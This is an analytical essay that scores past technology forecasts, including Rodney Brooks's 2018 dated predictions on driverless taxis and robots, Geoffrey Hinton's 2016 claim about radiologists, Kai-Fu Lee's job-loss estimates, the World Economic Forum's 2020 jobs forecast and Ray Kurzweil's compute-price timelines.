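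The defence is weaker for promises about scale. The million trips a day that Waymo promised is still eight to twelve times its present number. If its rides nationwide grow by 50% a year, as they did in California, Waymo will reach a million a day in 2031 or 2032, nine or ten years late. Expanding to new cities could speed up growth, and weak demand or another accident like Cruise's could slow it. Zimmer's essay also said that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025, and this has not begun to happen.

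The product has also changed. Brooks points out that "self-driving car" first meant a family car that anyone could own and send anywhere, which is close to what Musk promised in 2015. The self-driving cars people can use today are mostly taxis that operate within a mapped area, with staff on call.

Most of the companies that named a date also gained little from being right that robotaxis were coming. Ford and Lyft had given up developing their own by the end of 2022. GM did the same in December 2024, when Waymo was already giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week.

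## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a set of forecasts about cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He complained that pundits could say what they liked about AI because nobody held them responsible for being wrong. He also listed the car companies' own target dates and expected them to miss every one. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) recalls the hype around the time of his predictions, when many people thought truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

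Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "NET 2025" means something will happen no earlier than 2025, "BY 2025" means it will happen by the end of that year, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050. Some rows of his tables have both a NET and a BY date, and some have separate dates for a laboratory demonstration and a product. Excluding spaceflight, he made 39 dated claims: 28 NETs, 4 NIMLs, 6 BYs and one that gives a year with no label.

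So 32 of the 39 predictions are one-sided and would still be correct if the event happened very late. Someone involved with the forecasting site Metaculus asked in the comments whether Brooks thought each event had a 50% chance of having happened by its date. Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before the NET dates. He told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

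### How Brooks chose the dates

By January 2018, Brooks had worked in AI for 42 years. The columnist Michael Hiltzik notes that Brooks had directed AI laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He based his predicted dates on expert intuition, but he also gave some rules of thumb.

Brooks based his predictions mainly on how much of a technology already existed. Electric cars were easy, in his view, because companies had been making brakes, windscreen wipers and steering systems for a century. The hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through airless tubes at hundreds of miles per hour, was hard because almost every part of it was new. He considered a technology a very long way off if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, and still a long way off if only prototypes existed. If people already used versions of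 it on a large scale, the next step might come fairly soon, unless nobody wanted it.

Brooks also expected adoption to be slow even when the technology works. His example was IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet that engineers defined in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. He wrote that, using his own rules, he would have predicted universal use by about 2010. At the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type of traffic.

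Self-driving cars had also taken a long time to develop. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway at 90 kilometres per hour. Brooks wrote that researchers then spent thirty years improving the driving and hardly worked on picking up passengers, dropping them off or dealing with the police. He expected cities to help by giving driverless cars their own lanes and districts, but only after years of local argument.

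In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks says that a research idea usually needs 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build in months. In mid-2025 no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on the buses was for them. Large-scale deployment typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy has taken more than 50 years of large-scale use. Brooks argues that people make bad predictions when they see one of these processes moving quickly and assume that the others will move as quickly.

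A reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different. But the reader had a point about software, since more than a billion people were using AI less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Most businesses have not rebuilt their work around AI, though, which would be closer to what Brooks means by deployment.

Brooks also allowed less time for robots to develop than his own rules suggest. Brooks (2025) says that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time. But in 2018 he predicted that a robot that carries parcels into a house would be demonstrated no earlier than 2025 and deployed no earlier than 2028, only three years later. These were earliest dates, so they don't contradict the rule, but they help to explain why he later thought he had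 been too hopeful.

### Brooks's own verdict

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". A "no earlier than" prediction can be correct and still too optimistic. For example, he had said that electric cars would make up 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, though some people had told him his prediction was far too gloomy.

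That July he stopped updating the long tables. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, judged seven items before their dates had arrived and left 19 open. Two of the seven early verdicts and three of the open items concern spaceflight. The other five early verdicts are all on NET claims, and he counted all five as correct:

- 30% of American car sales are electric (NET 2027)
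- a major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area so that driverless cars can have it to themselves (NET 2027)
- driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (NET 2028)
- a robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed (NET 2028)
- robots carry parcels from a vehicle into the house as a regular service (NET 2028)

These verdicts are reasonable. Brooks says that no robot can reliably do even one of the tasks involved in caring for the elderly, and that he was wrong to expect governments to pay for the research as populations aged. The taxi verdict is the least certain. He argued that Waymo would be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not reach fifty a year later. Waymo has since passed ten, and one of its service areas can include several of the 100 biggest cities, such as Phoenix, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale.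 Even so, it is very unlikely to reach fifty by the end of 2027.

The city ban also has a BY date of 2031. Brooks says this half is in "grave danger" because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has even considered a ban.

### Scoring the claims again

The table covers the claims about driverless cars and AI that can be judged now. It leaves out flying cars, electric-car sales and a scheme for moving cars underground, because these are not mainly about AI. The verdicts are based on the wording of each row in the 2018 tables and don't take into account conditions that Brooks stated elsewhere.

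| Claim | Date | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane is reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 | Right | No such lane opened |
| In such a lane, cars communicate and drive fast and close together | NET 2024 | Right | No such lane opened |
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops run in a major US city | NET 2022 | Wrong | Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 |
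| Such taxis run in ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Right | Waymo passed ten in 2026 |
| Driverless delivery vehicles work in part of a major US city | NET 2023 | Wrong | Nuro's driverless vans took pizzas to customers in Houston from April 2021 |
| Cars park themselves in a profitable garage with no people in it | NET 2023 | Right | A garage in Stuttgart won approval in November 2022, but people used it too |
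| Driverless taxis stop wherever the passenger wants | NET 2032 | Wrong | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |
| Investors want more than "X + deep learning" | NET 2021 | No clear test | Brooks said nobody would know exactly when this changed |
| The press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics to measure progress | NET 2022 | No clear test | Opinions changed gradually |
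| A "next big thing" beyond deep learning emerges | NET 2023 | Right | Nothing had replaced deep learning |
| Laboratory robot gets around almost any US home | NET 2026 | Right | No demonstration covered so wide a range of homes |
| Laboratory robot carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | NET 2025 | Right | In a 2019 promotional film, the robot stops at the doorstep |
| Laboratory chatbot keeps long-term context and avoids obvious patterns | NET 2023 | Right | Facebook's BlenderBot 2 (2021) remembered earlier chats, but it was much less fluent than ChatGPT |
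| Academics discuss the limits of deep learning | BY 2017 | Already true | Brooks published the claim in 2018 |
| The technical press reports those limits | BY 2018 | Right | Several articles appeared that year |
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | BY 2020 | Doubtful | See below |
| The "next big thing" emerges | BY 2027 | Doubtful | See below |
| A chatbot with long-term context is in wide use | 2025 | Doubtful | ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past chats from April 2025 |

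Of the 13 "no earlier than" (NET) claims, 8 were right, 3 were wrong and 2 have no clear test. Of the other 5, 1 was right, 1 was already true and 3 are doubtful.

Brooks was "100% sure" of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates, so each wrong one adds a full point to his Brier score before averaging. Ten of the NETs in the table have reached their year and have a clear test. Two were wrong, which gives a score of 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Adding the wrong claim for 2032 and the four driverless and robot claims that he called early makes 3 misses in 15, which is also 0.20. On Brooks's own reading of the driverless claims, he has no misses and a perfect score of 0.

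All nine successful predictions could have failed by now, but only six (67%) were at much risk, meaning that companies or laboratories were trying to do the thing before Brooks's date. Of the other three, two were about freeway lanes that nobody was close to building, and one, about the technical press, was almost certain to come true. The prediction about the press was also the only one of the nine that required something to happen. Someone who believed in 2018 that none of these technologies would ever arrive would have got the other eight right too.

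Brooks deserves most credit for his prediction about driverless cars in ten cities. Several large companies were promising driverless fleets by 2021 or earlier, but he said this milestone would come no earlier than 2025. It came about a year after that, so 2025 was also a good estimate of the actual date.

Brooks may have judged his chatbot prediction too harshly. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic about deployment in 2025, because language models still lacked a proper memory of past events. ChatGPT's memory is cruder than a person's, and regular users recognise habits in its prose. But ChatGPT carries context from month to month, and it gained that ability on a large scale in 2025.

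### Waymo and the meaning of "driverless"

Brooks's prediction for 2032 was a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations in a major US city, even if it covered only part of the city. He noted in 2018 that Uber and ordinary taxis could already offer this with drivers. In January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He added a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark the prediction wrong. The category covers cases where something seems to have happened early but is not what companies had promised. He left this prediction out of his July 2026 count of open predictions, so he apparently considers it settled.

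Brooks's main argument is that people help Waymo's cars. Customers can call an agent from inside the car, other staff can tell the car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks replies to his critics that people may be happy with what Waymo delivered, but it isn't the self-driving car that companies had promised.

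Many readers think Brooks changed the definition to avoid a miss. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, the user sashank_1509 suspected that Brooks would reject any service that ever needed help, even once in a thousand miles. A year later, in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread calvinfo started on the same forum, bhelkey accused him of "rules lawyering". Others defended him, and one pointed out that his dates made sense as a reply to executives who were promising the same things within a few years.

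What Brooks wrote partly supports him. In the 2018 post, he doesn't mention remote staff, and he treats Waymo's empty cars in Phoenix as a sign that truly driverless cars had begun to appear. But Brooks (2019) said that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". He set this condition before any company offered the public a driverless service, so he did not invent it to explain away Waymo's success.

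However, Waymo's staff don't operate the cars in that sense. Brooks himself wrote in 2025 that they give advice and don't control the steering, brakes or accelerator. The 2021 edition of the SAE scale makes the same distinction and allows remote advice at level 4. To exclude Waymo, Brooks has to rule out human help of any kind, and he did that only after Cruise revealed in late 2023 how often its staff stepped in.

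He also applies the condition unevenly. When he judged the 50-city claim early, he agreed to count services with remote helpers, since the world had "changed out from under" him. That concession didn't affect the result, because Waymo was far short of 50 cities. The same concession on the 2032 claim would have made it a clear miss.

Readers also disagreed about how much help the cars need. Bhelkey cited California's figure of about 10,000 miles between disengagements for Waymo in 2024, but another user replied that disengagements include only full returns to manual control, not remote advice. Bhelkey accepted this and agreed that a car needing help every 10 to 20 minutes would not be self-driving. Brooks said in 2025 that the cars needed help every one or two miles, and in 2026 that they needed it "every few miles". California's data for summer 2026 show about one remote-assistance stop every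 200 miles. That figure may exclude advice given to moving cars, but it suggests that Waymo needs much less help than Brooks thought.

Brooks hardly uses a better defence, which is that his 2018 post said the driverless milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the real test was whether the owners were making money. It is unclear whether Waymo makes a profit. This condition could reverse all three "wrong" verdicts in the table, including the one on Nuro's pizza deliveries, which were a small trial. But it also makes the predictions much safer, because a company can carry millions of passengers for years and still lose money.

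His other objection to Waymo concerns the word "arbitrary". The app chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his own house. In August 2026 he described a ride that ended somewhere else even after he spent more than 20 minutes on the phone with customer support. This matters to a passenger with heavy bags, but the 2018 table used "arbitrary" in contrast to marked stops like those for buses. Waymo's passengers can name almost any address in the service area and get out close to it, so the service is much more like a taxi than a bus. On that reading, it arrived six and a half years after the prediction, less than half the 14-year minimum Brooks had predicted.

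One reader of the 2018 post suggested that the order of Brooks's events was more informative than the dates, and Brooks agreed that he had thought carefully about the order. He got the order wrong for driverless taxis, expecting a limited service with fixed stops to spread to 50 cities before any city had a flexible one. Waymo offered flexible stops in San Francisco before it reached ten cities, and it did so on ordinary streets among human drivers, without the special lanes and districts that Brooks thought driverless cars would need.

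Bhelkey made a similar complaint about home robots. When Brooks wrote in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around a cluttered home with steps, he excluded small four-legged robots as unsafe near children and unable to do anything useful. Neither condition was in the 2018 table. Another user replied that these robots scramble over clutter rather than going around it. Brooks had also specified "just about any US home", a very high standard that no robot had met by the end of 2025, so he was probably right even without the extra conditions.

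### What came after deep learning

Two of the doubtful BY claims are about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In one, Brooks said that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. *MIT Technology Review* came close in January 2019, when it analysed 16,625 research papers and suggested that the era "may come to an end". In June 2020 *The Economist* reported that people were beginning to understand AI's limitations. Neither article said that the era was over, and *MIT Technology Review* is a technology magazine, so it may not count as the popular press. Brooks had estimated in January 2019 that more than 99% of popular stories leaned towards calling deep learning the most important technical breakthrough in history.

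A generous grader could still mark the claim correct, because two or three articles would be enough to show that the press had "started". But the claim would be misleading about AI, since deep learning produced GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 in 2020 and has dominated the field ever since.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objected to this part of the post within days. He commented that the general method of building a system from adjustable parts and improving them step by step was not going away. Brooks replied that he had never meant that it was. He expected the hype about deep learning to collapse and a new "poster child" for AI to take its place within a few years.

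Brooks's most famous success was his prediction that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. In January 2024 he declared the prediction correct. He said that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, had become the next big thing in 2023, and that their key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, dated from 2017. He admitted to some luck, since ChatGPT came out a month before his window opened. He had not foreseen language models, and a year earlier he had still thought that the next big thing might be a combination of neural networks and symbolic logic.

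Sashank_1509 called the prediction "clearly false" because a large language model is deep learning on a larger scale. That description of the technology is correct. The 2017 paper describes a neural network with many layers, and Brooks wrote in 2026 that language models use the same kind of network as before, with many more layers. The claim that a paper would already exist was also very safe, because almost every successful idea in AI follows a long history of papers.

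The dispute affects only the "by 2027" half of the prediction, since "no earlier than 2023" is right on either view. If language models count, the "by 2027" half came true four years early. If they don't, it stays open until the end of 2027 and will probably fail, because nothing else is close to replacing deep learning.

Brooks's reply to LeCun is good evidence that he had public attention in mind, and ChatGPT did become the new poster child. But he also wrote in that reply that the new hype would be about "something different", and in the table he wrote "beyond deep learning". LeCun had suggested that he replace "deep learning" with "supervised learning", in which systems learn from examples labeled by people. Language models get most of their ability from predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabeled text. With LeCun's wording, the prediction would have been plainly right.

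## Jobs: radiologists, office work and the 2020 World Economic Forum forecast

When Brooks made his list, many people expected truck drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs to AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had named radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He made his prediction in Toronto on 27 October 2016, at a conference on the economics of machine learning run by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme.

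"People should stop training radiologists now," he told the audience. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" in five years or less, because it would get "a lot more experience". He conceded that it "might be ten years" but thought there were "plenty of radiologists already". DOTmed, a trade site for medical equipment, transcribes "better" as "a lot better", which would be harder to achieve.

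A neural network learns to recognise disease from scans that doctors have labelled, and it can gain far more experience than a radiologist. It can train on millions of scans, while a radiologist who reads 50 every working day sees about 350,000 in a thirty-year career. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers that nobody on stage objected to this argument and that he found it compelling himself. The same year, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* also predicted that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

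Gans now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would read the scans, from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and how many scans patients would need.

### Does AI read scans better than radiologists?

Hinton's deadlines of October 2021 and October 2026 have both passed, but he didn't say which scans or which radiologists he meant. He was arguably right within five years about one kind of scan. In January 2020, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had read 500 mammograms more accurately than any of six radiologists.

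The best evidence from real clinics also concerns mammograms. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system first rated each scan for cancer risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest ratings and one radiologist read the rest.

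The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. That is about 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening and 44% less reading work for radiologists. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial tested AI working with radiologists rather than replacing them.

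Results on other scans depend on where the scans were made. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model for finding prostate cancer, tested on scans from outside its training data, had an 89% chance of rating a random patient with cancer as riskier than a random patient without it. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) says that such models can match experts in several countries but that their performance "collapses" when a hospital's scans are poor.

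Most radiology models look for only one finding in one type of image, according to the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes. General-purpose AI models can be given any scan, so tests of them are more relevant to Hinton's claim. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best AI model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model got 51%.

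The second version of the test has 200 cases and, like the Brier score, penalizes confident wrong answers. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, the best model was almost level with the radiologists.

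The cases were deliberately hard, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on routine scans. On Japan's radiology board examination, the same Gemini model scored 85.3%, compared with 65–83% for newly certified radiologists, according to OwnYourAI's *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*. But in *ABRA* (2026), which tests AI agents on the software that radiologists use to view scans, the best agent scored 0.25 out of 1 when the agents had to identify findings unaided, and most scored below 0.05. When given the correct findings, most could mark them on the images almost perfectly.

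Hinton's claim about reading scans was therefore wrong after five years and probably still wrong after ten, though by much less. A lenient grader could mark it correct because of the mammograms. But the advice to stop training radiologists follows only if AI is better at nearly all the scans they read, and by that standard the timing ratio is at least 2.0, counted from the five-year deadline. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports that in September *Science* published work on what the outlet calls the first expert-level general imaging AI. If other hospitals confirm that description, the ten-year version of Hinton's claim will look better, although the article's headline says he was wrong.

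### What happened to radiologists

The advice was much worse than the prediction. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% in ten years and that there was still a "huge shortage". *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, May 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016, to 400.

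According to Mousa's figures, which Gans cites, radiology had a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and its highest vacancy rates ever. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% in the same period, so the real increase was about 9%.

Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no trainees from 2017, they would have had roughly 1,000 fewer new radiologists a year from 2022, or about 5,000 fewer by now. They would have faced a bigger shortage with AI tools that still need a radiologist to check them. Some students did take such forecasts seriously. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic that Hinton's words were "consequential" and that some people had chosen other careers.

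### Why hospitals still need radiologists

In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), an interview from June, Hinton says he was wrong because he knew too little about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job that consisted entirely of interpreting scans.

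Most radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis, according to Gans. They also supervise scans, choose how to carry them out, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Some treat patients directly, for example by using live images to guide instruments through blood vessels.

Demand has grown too. Fortune reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. As a rough calculation, suppose diagnosis is a third of a radiologist's job and AI cuts the time spent on it by 44%, as it cut reading work in the Swedish trial. Each scan would then need about 15% less of a radiologist's time, but with 25% more scans, the total time needed would rise by about 6% (0.85 × 1.25 = 1.06). Even if AI did all the diagnosis, hospitals would need only 17% less of radiologists' time, assuming that the rest of the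 work grew in line with the number of scans.

Law and insurance slow adoption further. Mousa notes that a company that retrains an approved model may need a new approval. Insurers are reluctant to cover fully automated diagnosis because one fault in a program can harm patients in every hospital that uses it, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Hinton guessed in June that US regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans. The actual number was already well over 700 in 2025, so a shortage of approved products can't explain why radiologists still read scans.

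Hospitals also have to decide what happens when the AI and the radiologist disagree. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and AI executive, told Knowable Magazine that it is "not necessarily easy" to get radiologists to accept the AI's answer only when it is right. This is harder when the program presents a wrong answer as certain. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose some of their skill. In a 2025 Polish study that The Decoder cites, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they started using AI regularly, and in 22.4% of those they later performed without it.

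Companies are now trying to automate more of the reading. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a system from the company Aidoc that drafts complete reports from CT scans and chest X-rays. Aidoc has tested it on more than 20,000 cases, but it is still investigational, and radiologists use its drafts to write their own reports.

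### Hinton's new dates

In 2023 Hinton gave AI another 10 to 15 years, or until 2033 to 2038. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he estimated he was off by a factor of about three, which would move the five-year deadline to 2031. By June 2026 he was calling himself "way early" and predicting that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, but he gave no date.

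Hinton's defence that he meant only image analysis fits his prediction but not his advice to stop training radiologists, because losing a third of doctors' work would not be a reason to stop training them. His memory of the event has also changed. In June he recalled saying that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, which is stronger than what he said in the recording. He also called it "just a lecture at a hospital", but in the recording he is speaking at the Toronto conference and mentions having said the same thing at a hospital.

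Gans thinks radiology should make people less worried about other jobs, because it looked like one of the easiest professions to automate and is thriving. Hinton argues that the outcome depends on demand, which rises when scans get cheaper. He expects AI to replace call-centre staff completely, because customers won't want to complain more often when calls become cheaper to handle. His interviewer objected that staff spend longer on difficult calls when AI handles simple requests such as password resets. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that radiologists are a poor guide to work that is simpler, less regulated and not short of staff.

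### Kai-Fu Lee's shares and deadlines

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who now runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, made much broader forecasts. He gave several versions between 2017 and 2019, which differed in the share of jobs affected, the deadline and the verb he used for what would happen to them.

| Date and place | Share of jobs | What happens to them | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
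| 2017, interviews | 50% | AI displaces them | 2027 |
| 2018, his book *AI Superpowers* | 40–50% in the US | AI becomes capable of automating them | 2028 to 2038 |
| 2018, magazine interview | About 50% worldwide | They are "in danger" | 2033 to 2048 |
| January 2019, CBS's *60 Minutes* | 40% worldwide | They are "displaceable" | January 2034 |

None of these deadlines has passed, but in May 2024 Lee called the first forecast "uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). If "displace" means that people lose their jobs, the forecast requires half of all workers to lose theirs by the end of 2027, and nothing close to that has happened. By January 2019, Lee had also weakened the forecast by lowering the share and moving the deadline back by about six years.

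News reports of the *60 Minutes* interview blurred the difference between jobs that AI could automate and jobs that would be lost. ITPro's *AI expert claims 40% of jobs could be automated within 15 years* described what AI could do. Futurism wrote that AI "will displace" 40% of workers, and Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, used both "could" and "will". On the programme, Lee first said "displace", then changed it to "displaceable" when the interviewer repeated the claim. Lee makes the same distinction in the book. In its review, AI and Faith notes that he expected fewer jobs to be lost than AI could automate, although he also expected workers to lose bargaining power.

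Lee estimated job losses by looking at jobs task by task. He told IEEE Spectrum that AI could beat people at a given task but couldn't create or plan strategy, and asked how many jobs are "simple repetitions of tasks that can be optimized". His examples included telemarketing, dishwashing, fruit picking and truck driving. People still do almost all truck driving. In the book, he started from an estimate by the consultancy PwC that 38% of US jobs were at high risk. He then added about 10% for businesses that AI companies might replace entirely with a new kind, such as shops without cashiers.

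Small choices in this method can change the result greatly. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University rated whole occupations and put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. In 2016 researchers for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked instead at the tasks individual workers said they did and got 9%. People with the same job title do different things, and many of them have some tasks that are hard to automate.

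Estimates of how many jobs are at risk also depend on the share of tasks AI must be able to do before a job counts as automatable. If AI can do 60% of the tasks in every job, a researcher using a 50% threshold will count every job as at risk, and one using a 70% threshold will count none. Neither result is a forecast of what employers will do, as the radiologists' case shows.

Lee's forecasts about capability could still come true. AI can already do many office tasks, but doing a whole job is harder. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

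### How 300 employers' answers became 85 million jobs

In October 2020 the World Economic Forum estimated that by 2025 a shift of work from people to machines might displace 85 million jobs, while 97 million new roles might emerge. The figures cover 15 industries in 26 economies. According to the NZ Herald, the Forum's estimates two years earlier were 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, so the expected net gain had fallen from 58 million to 12 million.

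The totals come from a survey of executives. Sibur's *The labour market is harnessing the power of technology* says that nearly 300 companies took part, together employing 8 million people. The World Economic Forum's *Chapter 2. Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025* reports that, on average, they expected roles that were becoming redundant to shrink from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce (6.4 percentage points) and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5% (5.7 points).

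Applied to 8 million employees, these changes amount to about 510,000 jobs lost and 460,000 gained. The Forum then scaled the answers up to whole economies, which multiplied the losses by more than 160. This scaling assumes millions of small firms would behave like 300 mostly large ones.

The net gain in the published totals clearly didn't come from the employers' answers alone, because the companies expected to lose more roles than they gained. The Forum may have assumed that the workforce would grow. With a constant workforce of 1.47 billion people, the companies' answers would give about 94 million jobs lost and 84 million created. If the workforce grew from 1.47 billion to 1.57 billion, the same answers would give 85 million lost and 97 million created, which matches the published totals. The Forum may instead have used a different calculation, such as separate weights for each country.

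Nobody can properly check the forecast's totals, because no statistical office records whether a job was lost to a machine, a recession or a move abroad, and the forecast's "may" allows for any outcome. The net gain of 12 million is no easier to test. American employers alone added more than 15 million jobs between October 2020 and the end of 2025, but much of that was recovery from the pandemic.

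The Forum also expected people and machines to spend equal time on current work tasks by 2025. In its survey for the 2025 edition of the report, employers said that people did 47% of tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two shared 30%. Even if machines are credited with half of the shared tasks, their share is only 37%, so this forecast failed.

The Forum also listed jobs that it expected to decline, including data-entry clerks, secretaries, and accountants and auditors. It had also listed accountants and auditors in 2018. In the United States, their number rose from about 1.4 million in 2020 to nearly 1.6 million in 2024, a poor result for the forecast, though in only one country.

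### Young programmers

Software developers were on the Forum's list of growing jobs, but AI may now be reducing their employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records covering millions of American workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers grew.

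The pattern was similar in other occupations that AI affects most, such as customer service. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by 13% relative to those in less affected work, after allowing for changes at each company. The falls were concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work. This is roughly what Lee's method predicts, though here the result is for beginners, who often do the most routine parts of a job.

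Other causes could explain some of the decline. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates later made them more cautious. The Budget Lab at Yale University reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible because developers in their early twenties are a tiny part of the workforce. But the data in both studies end in 2025, before AI agents could often finish a day's programming on their own, so the studies may understate what is happening to beginners now.

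## Ray Kurzweil's dates from the price of computing

Ray Kurzweil bases his predictions on the price of computing power, whereas Kai-Fu Lee started from the tasks that AI might take over. Kurzweil is an inventor who made his name with a reading machine for the blind and joined Google in 2012. The date he repeats most often is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a strong version of the Turing test.

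### From a price curve to a date

Kurzweil plots how many calculations per second a thousand dollars has bought since the mechanical calculators of around 1900, and extends the curve. He then estimates the speed of the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he took 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which gives the "hundred trillion connections" he mentions in his 2002 *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*. He assumed that each connection does 200 calculations per second:

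10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil projected from his curve that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power in 2019. He allowed about ten more years for software, because fast hardware is no use without the right program.

His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the reasoning to 2045, his date for the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. Kurzweil estimates that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, and the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. The computers bought in a year in the mid-2040s would then perform 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times as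 many as all those brains. AI Impacts asks why the singularity should come so much later than the early 2030s, when, by the same figures, a year's new computers would already match all living human brains.

A billionfold improvement in about thirteen years means doubling every five months. Graphics chips have taken two years or more to double their performance per dollar. Kurzweil expects the rate of growth to increase, because better computers help people design the next ones.

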